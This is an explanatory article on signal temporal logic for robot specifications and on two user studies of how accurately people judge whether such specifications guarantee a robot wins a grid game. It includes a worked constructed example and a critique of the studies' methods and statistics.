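# Expert accuracy and overconfidence when validating robot behavior against signal temporal logic specifications

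## Signal temporal logic and the question reviewers are asked

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for stating what a measured quantity must do and by when. *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals* (Maler and Nickovic, 2004) introduced it as a way to check recordings of continuous signals. Its first applications were in analog circuits, and roboticists have since adopted it to state where a robot must go, what it must avoid and how long it has.

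Many researchers describe signal temporal logic (STL) formulas as readable by humans, and some hope that people will read and approve them before anyone relies on a robot that uses them. Two experiments at MIT Lincoln Laboratory tested how well people can do this. Reviewers were right 45% of the time in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) and 65% of the time in *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024). To interpret these figures, readers need some knowledge of STL and of the exact question the reviewers faced, which is harder than it first appears.

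### How a formula works

STL describes signals, which are values that change over time. For a robot, the signal is usually its position at each moment, and one complete run yields one trajectory, or trace. The smallest formula is a predicate, which compares a value with a threshold at a single moment. For example, "x < 2" is true whenever the robot's x-coordinate is below 2. Larger formulas combine predicates using "and", "or" and "not" in their usual senses.

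Time comes in through three operators, each with an interval from a to b attached:

- "Always", written $G_{[a,\,b]}\,\varphi$ (G for "globally"), is true if φ holds at every moment of the interval.
- "Eventually", written $F_{[a,\,b]}\,\varphi$ (F for "finally"), is true if φ holds at one moment of the interval or more.
- "Until", written $\varphi\,U_{[a,\,b]}\,\psi$, is true if ψ holds at some moment of the interval and φ holds from now up to that moment.

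The interval is measured from the time when the formula is evaluated, so $G_{[5,\,10]}$ evaluated at time 100 covers times 105 to 110. A trajectory satisfies a whole formula if the formula is true at time 0. STL differs from the older linear temporal logic (LTL) in its timed intervals and numerical thresholds. LTL describes sequences of discrete states and can express order but not deadlines in seconds.

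Everything longer is a combination of these parts. Maler and Ničković, in *Monitoring Properties of Analog and Mixed-Signal Circuits*, give an example from circuit testing: whenever a trigger fires, the signal x must drop below 1 in absolute value within 600 time units and then stay there for at least 300. The core of their formula is

$$\text{trigger rises} \rightarrow F_{[0,\,600]}\; G_{[0,\,300]}\,(|x| < 1).$$

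The inner interval starts at whatever time satisfies the outer operator, so the quiet stretch may end as late as 900 units after the trigger, a number that does not appear in the formula. Nested operators like these are a common source of errors. A single wrong letter can also change a formula's meaning. Ye and Yin (2026), in *Feedback Makes Perfect*, report a case in which a user wanted a projector blind to remain closed for five minutes and a language model produced $F_{[0,\,300]}$ instead of $G_{[0,\,300]}$. A blind that closes for only an instant during that time satisfies the $F$ formula.

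Even specialists define "until" differently, and some get it wrong. Donzé and co-workers require φ to hold at the first and last instants as well as between them, while Maler and Ničković require it only between them. The appendix of Hurley and colleagues and *A Smooth Robustness Measure of Signal Temporal Logic for Symbolic Control* (2020) both swap the two formulas, so that the first is the one that must eventually come true. This mistake did not affect the 2024 experiment, whose formulas used only F and G.

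Signal temporal logic formulas are readable in the narrow sense that they can be put into English. Siu and colleagues quote a formula that an algorithm inferred from data, and anyone can translate it using the definitions above: either z stays below 1.69 from time 470 to 491 and $v_y$ is at least 3.31 from 473 to 490, or z does not stay below 1.69 and y falls below 10.54 at some point between 473 and 491. The translation is not much help in working out what a system that obeys the formula would do.

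### Robustness

A plain yes or no hides how close a run came to failing. STL therefore has a second, numerical reading, the robustness of a trajectory with respect to a formula. Donzé, Ferrère and Maler (2013), in *Efficient Robust Monitoring for STL*, start from the predicate x < c and assign it the value c − x, which is positive when the predicate is true, negative when it is false, and larger in size the further x lies from the threshold. The rest follows by fixed rules. "Not" flips the sign, "and" takes the smaller of two values, and "or" takes the larger. For the temporal operators,

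$$\rho(G_{[a,\,b]}\,\varphi,\,t) = \min_{t' \in [t+a,\;t+b]} \rho(\varphi,\,t'), \qquad \rho(F_{[a,\,b]}\,\varphi,\,t) = \max_{t' \in [t+a,\;t+b]} \rho(\varphi,\,t').$$

The robustness of "always" is the smallest margin over the interval, and the robustness of "eventually" is the largest. Suppose a robot is 3, 1.5, 0.5 and 2 meters from a wall at four successive steps, and the predicate is "distance greater than 1". The margins are 2, 0.5, −0.5 and 1. Over these steps, "always" has robustness −0.5, a violation by half a meter, and "eventually" has robustness 2. "φ until ψ" combines the two rules. Each moment in the interval is assigned the smaller of ψ's margin at that moment and φ's worst margin so far, and the robustness is the largest of these values.

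Donzé and colleagues prove two useful properties of the robustness value. First, a positive value guarantees that the trajectory satisfies the formula and a negative value guarantees that it does not, while a value of exactly zero guarantees neither. Second, if the robustness is, say, 0.4, any other trajectory that stays less than 0.4 away from the first at every moment also satisfies the formula. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) describes a separate version that measures tolerance to delays instead of displacement.

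Maler points out a known weakness of the robustness value in *Some Thoughts on Runtime Verification*: it depends only on the signal's worst value, whether the signal stayed near that value or reached it in one short spike. A more important limit for human reviewers is that robustness measures how far the signal is from violating the formula, not whether the formula was a good one.

### Verification, validation and the reviewers' question

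Engineers distinguish verification, which means checking whether a system's behavior meets its specification, from validation, which means checking whether the specification matches what the responsible people want. Hurley and colleagues take this distinction from the IEEE software engineering standard and note that some other fields make the distinction differently. They describe validation as checking whether a product operates "in and only in the ways that I want it to".

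Engineers write some specifications by hand, algorithms infer others from recorded behavior, and language models now generate them from plain English requests. Proving that a robot meets a specification does not show that the specification is the right one, so someone still has to judge that.

Maler argues that formal verification depends on a faithful model of the system, formal requirements that correctly separate acceptable from unacceptable behavior, and a system small enough for the computation to finish. He thinks the first two conditions rarely hold for systems with physical parts, whose engineers almost never have a complete list of requirements. Human readers validate specifications to try to meet the second condition.

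The reviewers' question is easy to confuse with trace checking, the much simpler problem of determining whether one trajectory satisfies one formula. Software does this efficiently. The algorithm of Donzé and colleagues computes the robustness of any recorded run in time proportional to the number of recorded points, and it needs no model of the robot.

The two experiments asked instead whether every run that satisfies the formula is acceptable. Let T be the set of all trajectories that the robot's movement rules permit, T(φ) the ones among them that satisfy the formula φ, and W the acceptable ones, which in the experiments meant the ones that win a game. Trace checking asks whether a given trajectory belongs to T(φ). Siu and colleagues' reviewers had to decide whether

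$$T(\varphi) \neq \emptyset \quad \text{and} \quad T(\varphi) \subseteq W.$$

In both experiments, "valid" means that at least one permitted run satisfies the formula and every permitted run that satisfies it wins. Logic textbooks instead use the word for a formula that is always true.

The robot's movement rules matter as much as the formula. A formula over x and y can allow a robot to jump across the map in one step, and the reviewer has to know that this robot cannot. The reviewer therefore has to consider the formula, the map and the movement rules together, and reason about a set of runs that is usually far too large to list.

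A single losing run that satisfies the formula therefore proves the specification invalid, however many winning runs also satisfy it. A winning run that satisfies the formula shows only that T(φ) and W have a member in common, and an invalid specification can easily have thousands of such runs. Hurley and colleagues treat a losing run as "effectively a proof by contradiction" and concede that checking a few winning runs is not an exhaustive search.

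It is fair to object that this isn't validation, because if a program can decide who wins, then "does this formula guarantee a win?" is strictly a verification problem that a computer could answer. Hurley and colleagues accept the objection. They chose a game because it supplies an objectively correct answer to score people against, and they let "win the game" stand in for intents that nobody can write down as precisely, such as "watch out for nearby cyclists". They argue that if people struggle with the simple intent, they will probably struggle more with the vague one. That seems reasonable, although a reviewer of a real robot might know the domain well in a way that no participant knew the game.

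### A constructed example

This example is invented and comes from neither experiment, but its rules copy the game in Hurley and colleagues' study. A robot moves on a grid, one square up, down, left or right at each step. It starts at (0,0) and its goal is (5,5). A red guard stands still at (3,3) and tags the robot whenever it comes within one square, diagonals included, so the dangerous area is the nine squares with x and y both from 2 to 4. The robot wins if it reaches the goal within 30 steps without being tagged. A tagged robot loses but can keep moving. The run ends when the robot reaches the goal, and the robot counts as standing there for any remaining steps.

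Formula A is

$$F_{[0,\,30]}(x = 5 \text{ and } y = 5) \;\text{ and }\; G_{[0,\,20]}(x < 2 \text{ or } y > 4).$$

The first clause requires the robot to arrive, a kind of requirement that computer scientists call liveness. The second is a safety requirement that confines the robot to the two left-hand columns and the rows above the guard's reach. An obvious route goes straight up the left edge to (0,5) and then right along the top, and it wins in ten steps. Six routes satisfy the formula in ten steps, the minimum, and all six win, as does every other satisfying run that arrives by step 20. A reviewer could sketch runs for quite a while without finding a problem.

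But the second clause no longer applies after step 20, and the robot has until step 30 to reach the goal. The robot can shuttle between (0,0) and (0,1) for 18 steps, then move through (0,1) to (1,1), reaching it at step 20. It continues through (2,1) and (3,1), and at step 23 it enters (3,2), directly below the guard, who tags it. It then goes through (4,2) and (5,2) and up the right-hand side, reaching the goal at step 28. The robot loses the game even though this run satisfies both clauses, so formula A is invalid.

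At each step, the margin of "x < 2 or y > 4" is the larger of 2 − x and y − 4. The margin is 2 while the robot shuttles on the left edge and 1 at (1,1), so the clause's robustness, the minimum over steps 0 to 20, is 1. The run meets the safety clause with one square to spare and still passes right under the guard three steps later. A trace checker would correctly report that the run satisfies formula A.

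Formula A does not favor short routes, so a planner that accepts any satisfying run can return this one, even though the 18-step delay may seem odd. An actual robot might also start late for an ordinary reason, such as a blocked corridor or a low battery.

Formula B closes the gap by extending the second interval:

$$F_{[0,\,30]}(x = 5 \text{ and } y = 5) \;\text{ and }\; G_{[0,\,30]}(x < 2 \text{ or } y > 4).$$

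The late run now fails, with a robustness of −2 on the second clause, reached at (4,2). Another bad run might still satisfy B, so the check has to cover all runs. All nine dangerous squares have x of at least 2 and y of at most 4, so a robot on any of them breaks the second clause at that step. No satisfying run can therefore enter the guard's reach at any step from 0 to 30, and the first clause requires every satisfying run to reach the goal in that time. Such runs exist, as the ten-step route along the left edge shows, so formula B is valid.

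It also forbids some winning runs. The robot could win in ten steps by going right along the bottom row and up the column x = 5, without coming near the guard, but it would violate B as soon as it reached (2,0). Under the experiments' definition, a specification can exclude winning runs and still be valid, provided it allows at least one of them and no losing runs.

Formula C keeps B's second clause and tightens the deadline:

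$$F_{[0,\,5]}(x = 5 \text{ and } y = 5) \;\text{ and }\; G_{[0,\,30]}(x < 2 \text{ or } y > 4).$$

Each move changes one coordinate by one, and the goal is ten moves away, so no run can satisfy C. The formula is not itself contradictory, since a robot that could jump to (5,5) would satisfy it.

These cases correspond to the three answers that Siu and colleagues offered their reviewers in 2023: valid (B), invalid because no plan can meet the specification (C), and invalid because the specification allows plans that lose (A). C needs a separate answer because it has no satisfying runs, which makes the claim "every satisfying run wins" vacuously true. A reviewer who only looks for losing runs will find none and may conclude that the specification is valid. Tightening A into B removed the losing runs, but tightening B into C removed all the satisfying runs, so a stricter formula is not always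 a safer choice for the reviewer.

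## The 2023 experiment: judging whether a specification always wins the game

Siu and colleagues designed their 2023 experiment to test the common claim that formal specifications are human-interpretable. Researchers make this claim in titles and abstracts and use it to argue for logic over other ways of describing behavior. They seldom say which people should be able to interpret the specifications, or how well they must understand the specifications for the claim to hold.

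### The claim and the reasons for it

Mohammadinejad, Deshmukh and colleagues (2019) give a typical version of this argument in *Interpretable Classification of Time-Series Data using Efficient Enumerative Techniques*. They argue that ordinary machine learning often produces classifiers that people cannot interpret, while STL allows "human-interpretable specification of continuous system requirements", such as the requirement that a car stop before it hits an obstruction. Their algorithm learns STL formulas from labeled recordings. It tries shorter formulas first and stops at the first one that classifies the recordings accurately enough, so the results tend to be short, which the researchers consider an advantage.

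Two years after the experiment, Ferfoglia, Silvetti and colleagues (2025) were still making the claim. They write in *Guided by Stars* that STL avoids the vagueness of natural language "while still being easy to translate in common words". The paper describes STELLE, a program that classifies recordings and explains each prediction with STL formulas. It also simplifies formulas before presenting them. For example, it rewrites $\neg\, G_{[0,\,20]}\, G_{[5,\,10]}\,(x \le 0.3)$ as $F_{[5,\,30]}\,(x > 0.3)$, which has the same meaning and is much easier to read. They measure readability by counting the symbols and distinct variables in a formula, which is convenient but doesn't measure what a reader understands.

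Advocates rarely explain why formulas should be interpretable, so Siu and colleagues tried to reconstruct the reasoning. Researchers who use the word seem to mean that most or all of the numbers in a specification stand for something, such as a position or a deadline. Sometimes they also mean that the specification is not too long, though they don't give a limit. A deep neural network meets neither criterion, because it contains a great many numbers and most of them don't correspond to anything a person could name. Advocates add that a formula can always be translated into ordinary language.

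These facts make it reasonable to guess that people will understand formulas better than neural networks, but they don't show that people understand formulas well enough to check a robot. Siu told MIT News (2023) that researchers confuse precise semantics with interpretability. Engineers originally wanted formal specifications so that programs called model checkers could prove what a system can and cannot do. For that purpose, a specification has to be precise but doesn't have to be easy for people to read.

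Translating a formula into words also takes more work than the claim suggests. Siu and colleagues reprint part of an older LTL formula for a robot search game involving a dog, a cat and a mouse, and it is a long string of nested symbols. The original paper includes an English explanation, but the researchers wrote it by hand, as is usual in the field. A user who received only the formula would have to work out its meaning alone.

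Even a good translation might not be enough for validation. Hurley and colleagues borrow Sanneman and Shah's distinction between perceiving information about a system, comprehending it, and predicting what the system will do. They argue that validation requires people to predict the system's behavior, not just to say what a formula means.

### How often researchers test the claim

Before running the experiment, Siu and colleagues checked whether researchers who claim that people can interpret formal specifications had tested that claim. They searched Web of Science, a database of academic papers, for work from 2012 to 2022 that mentions "temporal logic" together with "interpretable", "explainable" or "transparency". The search returned 38 papers, 25 of which they judged to be on topic because those papers made the claim.

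They scored the 25 papers on two scales that Tim Miller and colleagues had used in 2017 on papers from a workshop on explainable AI. On the first scale, a paper earned one point for citing social science that supports its approach to interpretability, and a second point if its algorithm also used the cited method. Twenty-two papers scored 0, three scored 1 and none scored 2. On the second scale, a paper earned a point if people other than its authors had tried to interpret the specifications. All 25 scored 0.

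The zero is convincing for those 25 papers, but other studies had tested readers of formal languages. Zimmerman, Lundqvist and Leveson, in *Investigating the Readability of State-Based Formal Requirements Specification Languages*, ran a reader test with aerospace applications and varied six features of the notation, such as how it represents the system's overall structure. Their languages describe a system as a machine that moves between states, so a search for "temporal logic" would probably miss their paper. Siu and colleagues themselves discuss earlier reader tests of LTL and of Z, another specification language. All the participants in those tests had at least some training in formal methods.

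*Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) presents a user study of ASQ-IT, an interface for asking about an agent's behavior using formulas in a version of LTL for finite runs. The researchers report that the participants, who had no training in logic, were remarkably good at interpreting and formulating queries. Some confused "behind" with "in front of", and some ignored the constraints on the agent's trace because they didn't understand them. The study is good evidence that a careful interface can get novices to read small temporal formulas. However, a query only picks out some behavior to look at, whereas reviewers in the 2023 experiment had to judge every run that a formula allows.

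Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, ran a much larger audit of explainable AI in general. Siu co-wrote the paper, so it is not an independent check on the first audit. The team worked with a professional librarian for three months and found 18,254 papers in the Scopus database. They read the 253 whose titles or abstracts contained phrases such as "user evaluation" or "human feedback". Of these, 16 were off topic, 109 contained no evaluation by people, and 128 contained one. Those 128 are 0.7% of the 18,254 papers.

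This figure is probably too low. The researchers read only the 253 papers and counted all the others as untested. Their search required a word such as "human" or "user" just before a word such as "test", "trial" or "interview", but the second group of words did not include "study". They would have counted a paper as untested if its abstract mentioned only "a user study with 40 participants".

Suh and colleagues accept that the search is imprecise but reply that even a tenfold error would raise the figure only to 7%. Smaller surveys they cite suggest the error could be larger. Nauta and co-workers looked at 300 papers from leading AI conferences and found that about one in five included an evaluation with users. Wells and Bednarz found user tests in 8 of 25 papers on explainable reinforcement learning, and Miller and co-workers found none in 23. These surveys covered different kinds of papers,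 so they don't give a single corrected number, but "a minority, perhaps as much as a fifth" seems a safer summary than "fewer than 1%".

Suh and colleagues found that 13 of the 128 papers with human evaluations did not report how many people took part. In many of the studies, researchers only asked participants whether they found an explanation explainable, or which of two explanations was better when one was obviously bad. Such opinions are weak evidence of whether people can use an explanation. The 2023 experiment asked questions that had right and wrong answers.

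### Participants, cases and pay

Sixty-two adults completed the experiment. Siu and colleagues recruited members of the general public from the MIT Behavioral Research Lab's volunteer pool and sought experts by emailing formal methods research groups other than their own. The 13 participants who rated their familiarity with formal methods at 4 or 5 out of 5 made up the familiar group.

Participants first answered questions about their education and their experience with logic, mathematics and AI. They then learned the rules of the game, STL notation and how to read a decision tree. They also answered practice questions on the game and on each way of presenting a specification, and received feedback after every question. Each participant then judged 30 cases drawn at random from a set of 60.

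Each case paired a starting map for a grid-based game of capture the flag with an STL specification that constrained the blue team's plans. To win, a blue agent had to reach a flag and bring it back to the home region while avoiding any red agents. Only some maps had red agents, and the researchers told participants that these never moved. MIT News paraphrases the question as "If the robot follows these rules exactly, does it always win?"

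Participants answered "valid", "invalid" because no plan is possible (as with formula C), or "invalid" because a losing plan is allowed (as with formula A). They then rated their confidence on a five-point scale, and on average they were almost as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones.

The researchers presented the specifications in three formats:

- The formula format showed the raw STL.
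- The text format replaced every symbol with English words, put each condition on its own line and indented the nested parts.
- The tree format arranged the conditions as a decision tree, in which the reader starts at the top and follows branches according to which conditions hold. Several algorithms that infer STL from data already produce output in this form, and machine learning researchers often describe decision trees as intrinsically interpretable.

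The researchers measured a specification's complexity by its number of symbols, including repeats, which ranged from 17 to 49, and by its depth of nesting, which ranged from 2 to 4. Formula A in the constructed example has "and" at the top, F and G below it, "and" and "or" below those, and the comparisons at the bottom, so its depth is 3 or 4 depending on where the count starts. The specifications in the experiment were about as complex as that formula.

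Each participant received $5 for finishing and $0.67 for every correct answer, and whoever gave the most correct answers received an extra $25. Someone who guessed at random could expect to earn about $12, while someone with the average score earned roughly $14 before any bonus. Careful thought was therefore worth a couple of dollars to most people, though the best participants could also aim for the bonus.

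The researchers predicted that four things would improve accuracy and raise confidence: more familiarity with formal methods, more education, a format other than the raw formula, and a simpler specification. The results only partly supported this. A logistic regression, which estimates how several factors together affect the chance of a right answer, found effects of familiarity, education and whether the specification was valid. Participants with more familiarity scored slightly higher. The effect of education is less certain, because a simpler test of education against score was not statistically significant (p = 0.079). The paper lists no term for the individual participant in the regression, although each person answered 30 questions. If the analysis treated those answers as independent, it would have overstated the certainty of the findings about people's backgrounds.

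### Accuracy compared with guessing

The average participant got 13.6 of 30 cases right (45%), with a standard deviation of 6.1 cases (20 percentage points). If every participant had a 45% chance of being right on each case, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of only about 2.7 cases, so some participants must have been a good deal better at the task than others.

The participants' 45% accuracy was clearly better than the roughly 33% expected from picking one of the three answers at random. Answering "valid" every time, without reading anything, would have scored about 50%, because half of the 60 cases were valid. With 62 participants, the average is uncertain by about five percentage points in each direction, so the true figure for people like these could be anywhere from 40% to just over 50%. This is too uncertain to conclude that participants did worse than the always-valid rule,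 but there is no sign that reading the specifications let them beat it.

The always-valid rule would also be useless for approving specifications, since it never catches a bad one. A reviewer who is right 45% of the time but catches some bad specifications could be more useful than a rule that is right 50% of the time and catches none. Reviewers' accuracy on each kind of case is therefore more informative than their overall accuracy.

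Siu and colleagues compared how many answers each participant got right and wrong for each kind of specification. They report the gap as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation, where 0.8 is conventionally considered large. Participants were right more often than wrong on valid specifications (d = 0.82), but they were mostly wrong on specifications that allowed a loss, and that gap was larger (d = −1.12).

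Half of the cases were valid, and participants judged more than half of those correctly. Since their overall accuracy was 45%, they must have judged no more than about 40% of the invalid cases correctly. They did worst on the specifications that allowed a loss, which a reviewer most needs to catch because they look workable but can still lead to failure.

The scoring may make the participants look somewhat worse than they were. They chose among three answers, so a person who rejected a losing specification because "no plan can meet it" was marked wrong despite being right to reject it. In practice, such a rejection still keeps a bad specification away from the robot. Knowing how often this happened would show the accuracy of a plain accept-or-reject decision, which must have been at least 45% and was probably higher.

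### No detected effect of format or complexity

The format made no detectable difference to accuracy. This counts against the argument that people can understand formulas because formulas can be put into words, since the text format did that and left readers no symbols to forget or misread. Differences in the ratings collected after the experiment were small, but participants tended to prefer the text format to the other two, and several stressed the value of seeing the meaning of each symbol written out. They disagreed most about the tree, which some found the hardest format and others the easiest, or at least easier than the raw formula.

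A study of 62 people could fail to detect a modest benefit, so the result doesn't prove that wording is irrelevant. But it suggests that reading the notation was not the main difficulty. A reader who understood formula A perfectly in English would still have to notice the gap after step 20.

The finding on complexity is less certain. Neither the number of symbols nor the depth of nesting significantly predicted a right answer, but participants did get slightly more cases wrong as both measures rose. Siu and colleagues think stronger influences may have hidden a real effect. The range of complexity was also narrow. Siu told MIT News that the rule sets were no longer than a paragraph, "much shorter than anything you'd encounter in any real system".

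All the formulas in the experiment were short and accuracy was still low, which counts against the idea that short formulas are enough. The results also don't support using symbol count as a measure of readability, at least between 17 and 49 symbols. The experiment can't show that length is harmless, though, and it would be surprising if it were. Siu and colleagues note that Aasi and co-workers try to make learned formulas more concise, and call this a reasonable rule of thumb that still lacks evidence.

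### Why participants approved losing specifications

Siu and colleagues propose two explanations for the errors. One is affirmation bias, a general tendency to answer "valid". They link it to the psychologist Peter Wason's work on how people take longer to process negative information than positive information and tend to avoid the effort. The other is status quo bias, the preference for leaving things as they are. They also found signs of a similar pattern when they reanalyzed data from a study of LTL.

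The other explanation is that participants stopped too early. Herbert Simon called settling on the first good-enough option "satisficing". A participant who satisfices finds one plan that meets the specification and wins, then answers "valid" without asking whether another plan that meets it might lose. In the constructed example, this participant would find the ten-step route along the left edge and approve formula A.

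Both explanations predict good results on valid specifications and poor results on losing ones, so they are easy to confuse. Their predictions differ for specifications that no plan can meet. A person with a general leaning toward "valid" should get many of these wrong, while a person who looks for one winning plan should do well, because failing to find one suggests the right answer.

| Correct answer | Prediction if people lean toward "valid" | Prediction if people stop at the first winning plan | Result |
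|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | Mostly right | Mostly right | More right than wrong (d = 0.82) |
| Invalid, allows a loss | Mostly wrong | Mostly wrong if some allowed plans win | More wrong than right (d = −1.12) |
| Invalid, no plan possible | Mostly wrong | Mostly right | No significant difference reported |

The only row that distinguishes the explanations is inconclusive, because participants did not do notably well or badly on the impossible specifications. Both explanations could be partly right, or different people could have made different mistakes. The invalid cases were also split unevenly between the two kinds, so the result for the smaller group is less precise. The paper doesn't record how participants reasoned on each case, so the causes can only be inferred from the pattern of errors.

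Other explanations would produce much the same pattern. Some participants may have taken "valid" to mean that blue can win under the specification, rather than that blue must win, and so correctly answered a different question. The practice questions should have corrected this, but people can slip back into answering an easier question when they are tired or in a hurry. Participants may also have assumed that most specifications were sound, as they might with any instructions from a researcher. If so, answering "valid" when in doubt would be a sensible way to earn the most money.

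The 2024 experiment gives some reason to doubt that affirmation bias is a stable tendency. Hurley and colleagues found that a specification's validity did not significantly predict whether participants judged it correctly. However, they offered only two answers, and most of their participants had to construct example trajectories before answering. They also analyzed about a quarter as many answers as there were in the 2023 experiment, so they were less likely to detect a moderate bias. Taking the two experiments together, I think that people can easily overlook losing plans, but that how strongly they tend to approve specifications depends on how the researchers set up the task.

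Siu and colleagues suggest asking reviewers to choose the valid specification from several, instead of saying yes or no to a single one. This could reduce the problem, because choosing one specification means rejecting the others, so agreement would no longer be the easy answer. Neither experiment tested this.

### Objections to the design

Siu and colleagues deliberately included novices, and 49 of the 62 participants fell outside the familiar group. Many readers will object that members of the public can be expected to do poorly at formal logic after a short lesson. But Siu and colleagues expect most users of robots to have no training in formal methods, and the experiment is part of a larger project on robots and their human operators, especially in the military. They also note that advocates of interpretability rarely say which humans they mean, so testing the public is a fair test of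 their general claim.

That reply counters the general claim, but 45% is still not a good estimate for specialists. It is an average over two very different groups, whose proportions depended on who answered the invitations. The 13 familiar participants did only slightly better than the others, which supports the authors' case, but 13 people is a small sample.

Some of the low scores in 2023 may also come from participants who had stopped trying. In the 2024 experiment, Hurley and colleagues excluded eight participants who had given up, but Siu and colleagues describe no such exclusion. Excluding such participants would probably have raised the 2023 average, but it is impossible to say by how much.

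The task was also new to everyone. The researchers invented the scenarios for the experiment, and they agree that even the familiar group can fairly be treated as beginners. Formal methods specialists usually write specifications or build tools that use them, and seldom check by hand what a specification allows. Siu made the same point to MIT News. The researchers suspect that experience of breaking rules may help more than experience of constructing them, and they suggest studying how auditors, quality inspectors and lawyers learn to find violations.

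I think this is the strongest objection, because it leaves open how well people could do after practice at this task. The practice questions taught participants the game and the notation, but a few questions can't teach someone to search a large set of runs for a losing one. Several participants said that unfamiliar symbols had held them back, and a number said that the experiment was harder than they had expected. The authors' reply about symbols is sound, since the text format removed them without improving accuracy. They have no comparable reply about searching, and they say that training people to interpret specifications is an open question. So they make only a modest request of other researchers, which is to stop claiming that formal specifications are *inherently* interpretable and to give evidence for more specific claims.

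The incentives also differed from those in real robot validation. Participants earned the same amount for recognizing a valid specification as for catching a bad one, with no penalty for approving a specification that could lose. For a real robot, approving a bad specification usually does far more harm than sending back a good one, and the person responsible might lose a job or face legal consequences. Siu and colleagues acknowledge the difference and cite research showing that people react more strongly to losses than to equal gains. They suggest a version in which participants lose money for mistakes. This might make people more suspicious and reduce the number of bad specifications they approve, but it might also lead them to reject more good ones, so overall accuracy might not change much.

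The 45% accuracy depends on the mix of cases. Half of the specifications were invalid, meaning they allowed a loss, and participants had no way of knowing that proportion. Because they did better on valid specifications, the same people answering the same way would have scored higher on a set that was 90% valid and lower on one that was mostly invalid. Real reviewers would usually have some idea of how often the specifications they receive are sound. The authors don't know how that expectation would combine with a tendency to approve. For this and other reasons, they decline to apply their percentages directly to people who validate real robots.

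## The 2024 experiment: making reviewers construct example trajectories

Siu and colleagues suspected that many of their reviewers approved losing specifications because they stopped looking after finding one winning plan. In 2024, Hurley and colleagues, whose team included Siu, tested whether making reviewers look further before answering would help. Two groups had to construct example trajectories before judging each specification, while a control group only read the specification and answered.

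The method comes from active learning, which is any instruction in which students do things and think about what they are doing, such as writing exercises or discussion. In a 2014 meta-analysis of 225 studies, Freeman and co-workers found that active learning raised performance and lowered failure rates in science, engineering and mathematics courses. For a specification, the equivalent is building behavior that the formula allows. A reviewer who does this has to recall what the operators mean, apply them to the map and judge how the run ends.

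### One losing run or three winning runs

Reviewers in the two drawing groups steered the blue robot around the map and saved its trajectories. They had to produce one trajectory that satisfied the specification but lost the game before they could answer "invalid", and three that satisfied it and won before they could answer "valid".

The losing trajectory disproves the claim that every allowed trajectory wins. Three winning trajectories are much weaker evidence for it. If a tenth of the allowed trajectories lose and a reviewer picks three at random, all three will win 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). If only one in a hundred loses, all three will win 97% of the time.

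Reviewers had to construct winning trajectories, so their choices were also far from random. A person trying to win heads for the goal and keeps away from the guard, the behavior least likely to expose a gap in the specification. For formula A in the constructed example, a reviewer could draw three of the six ten-step routes, see all three win, and approve a specification that lets the robot walk under the guard after step 20. Hurley and colleagues wanted the requirement to make people explore what a specification allows before deciding.

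### Participants, specifications and groups

Fifty-five adults completed the experiment. Most came from the same MIT volunteer pool as in 2023, and a few responded to emails aimed at people with formal methods expertise. They earned $15 for finishing and $2 for each right answer. Before the main task, they watched short videos, worked through a tutorial and tried practice questions.

Each person judged ten specifications, each paired with a map. The game was simpler than the 2023 version because the robot had no flag to bring home, and the constructed example copies its rules. Participants answered either "valid" or "invalid", so someone guessing at random would be right half the time. Each specification had at least one trajectory that satisfied it, so the set contained no impossible cases like formula C.

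The specifications had 43 to 97 symbols and a nesting depth of 3 to 5. Participants saw the operators as words, like "AND", "NOT", "ALWAYS" and "EVENTUALLY", and each time interval as "from time A to time B". Hurley and colleagues deliberately did not translate the specifications any further into ordinary English. They cite Vinter and Loomes, whose research on the specification language Z found that people who read specifications in plain English use everyday reasoning where they need strict logic.

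They also wrote every constraint in terms of fixed map coordinates, not distances from the goal or the red players. A specification such as "eventually the distance from the goal is 0, and always the distance from any red player is more than 2" almost restates the rules for winning, and would have made the task trivial. This choice limits what the experiment can show about specifications that engineers write by hand, because a careful engineer would often prefer to use distances. Fixed coordinates better represent the specifications that algorithms infer from recorded data, which tend to be lists of bare thresholds like the "z < 1.69" that Siu and colleagues quoted in 2023.

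The 17 people in the control group could not draw trajectories on the screen. Eighteen people drew trajectories without feedback, so they could submit one that broke the specification and never find out. Sixteen drew with feedback from software that checked each trajectory against the specification, refused to save any that broke it and gave a hint about the problem. After three failed attempts in a row, they could give up on the question and guess, but Hurley and colleagues scored the guess as wrong. Four more people drew without feedback while thinking aloud. The researchers recorded them and excluded their results from the main analysis.

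The feedback helped only with trace checking. Reviewers still had to think of the trajectory that would reveal a flaw.

### Accuracy, time and frustration

Hurley and colleagues excluded eight people who seemed to have given up, using criteria they chose after looking at the data. In the control group, they excluded anyone who averaged less than one minute per question. In the drawing groups, they excluded anyone who averaged less than two minutes per question, submitted very short, meaningless trajectories on at least three questions, or gave up on at least three.

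| Group | People remaining | Average accuracy (standard deviation) | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 13 | 62% (13) | 20 minutes |
| Drawing without feedback | 15 | 66% (16) | 36 minutes |
| Drawing with feedback | 15 | 67% (16) | 40 minutes |

Overall accuracy was 65%. All three groups did significantly better than chance, but they did not differ significantly from one another. Drawing roughly doubled the time people spent, but it did not detectably improve their accuracy or bring their confidence closer to their accuracy. Hurley and colleagues conclude that accuracy between 60% and 70% would be unacceptable for most operational uses of automation.

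Fourteen of the 55 participants expressed confusion or frustration in their comments, using words such as "overwhelming" and "mind boggling". Eight of them had drawn without feedback, five were in the control group and only one had drawn with feedback, even though people who drew with feedback spent the longest on the task. Hurley and colleagues suggest that a successful save reassured people and that the hints helped after a failed one. Feedback may be worth providing just to reduce frustration, since reviewers who give up won't catch any errors.

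### What the drawings reveal about the answers

Without feedback, 34% of the trajectories people drew broke the specification, although the instructions told them to submit only trajectories that satisfied it. Some missed a time limit by a single step, some ignored whole parts of the specification, and some were too short to be meaningful. In the group with feedback, the software rejected 108 of 506 trajectories, or 21%. The two rates are not directly comparable, because people with feedback could learn from a rejection and try again. In both groups, people often failed to follow the specification even for a single trajectory of their own choosing.

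Hurley and colleagues predicted that people who drew more accurately would also judge more accurately. This held for valid specifications, where right answers were more likely than wrong ones to come with trajectories that satisfied the specification (p = 6.25 × 10⁻⁵). On invalid specifications, wrong answers were more likely than right ones to come with correctly drawn trajectories (p = 4.03 × 10⁻⁸).

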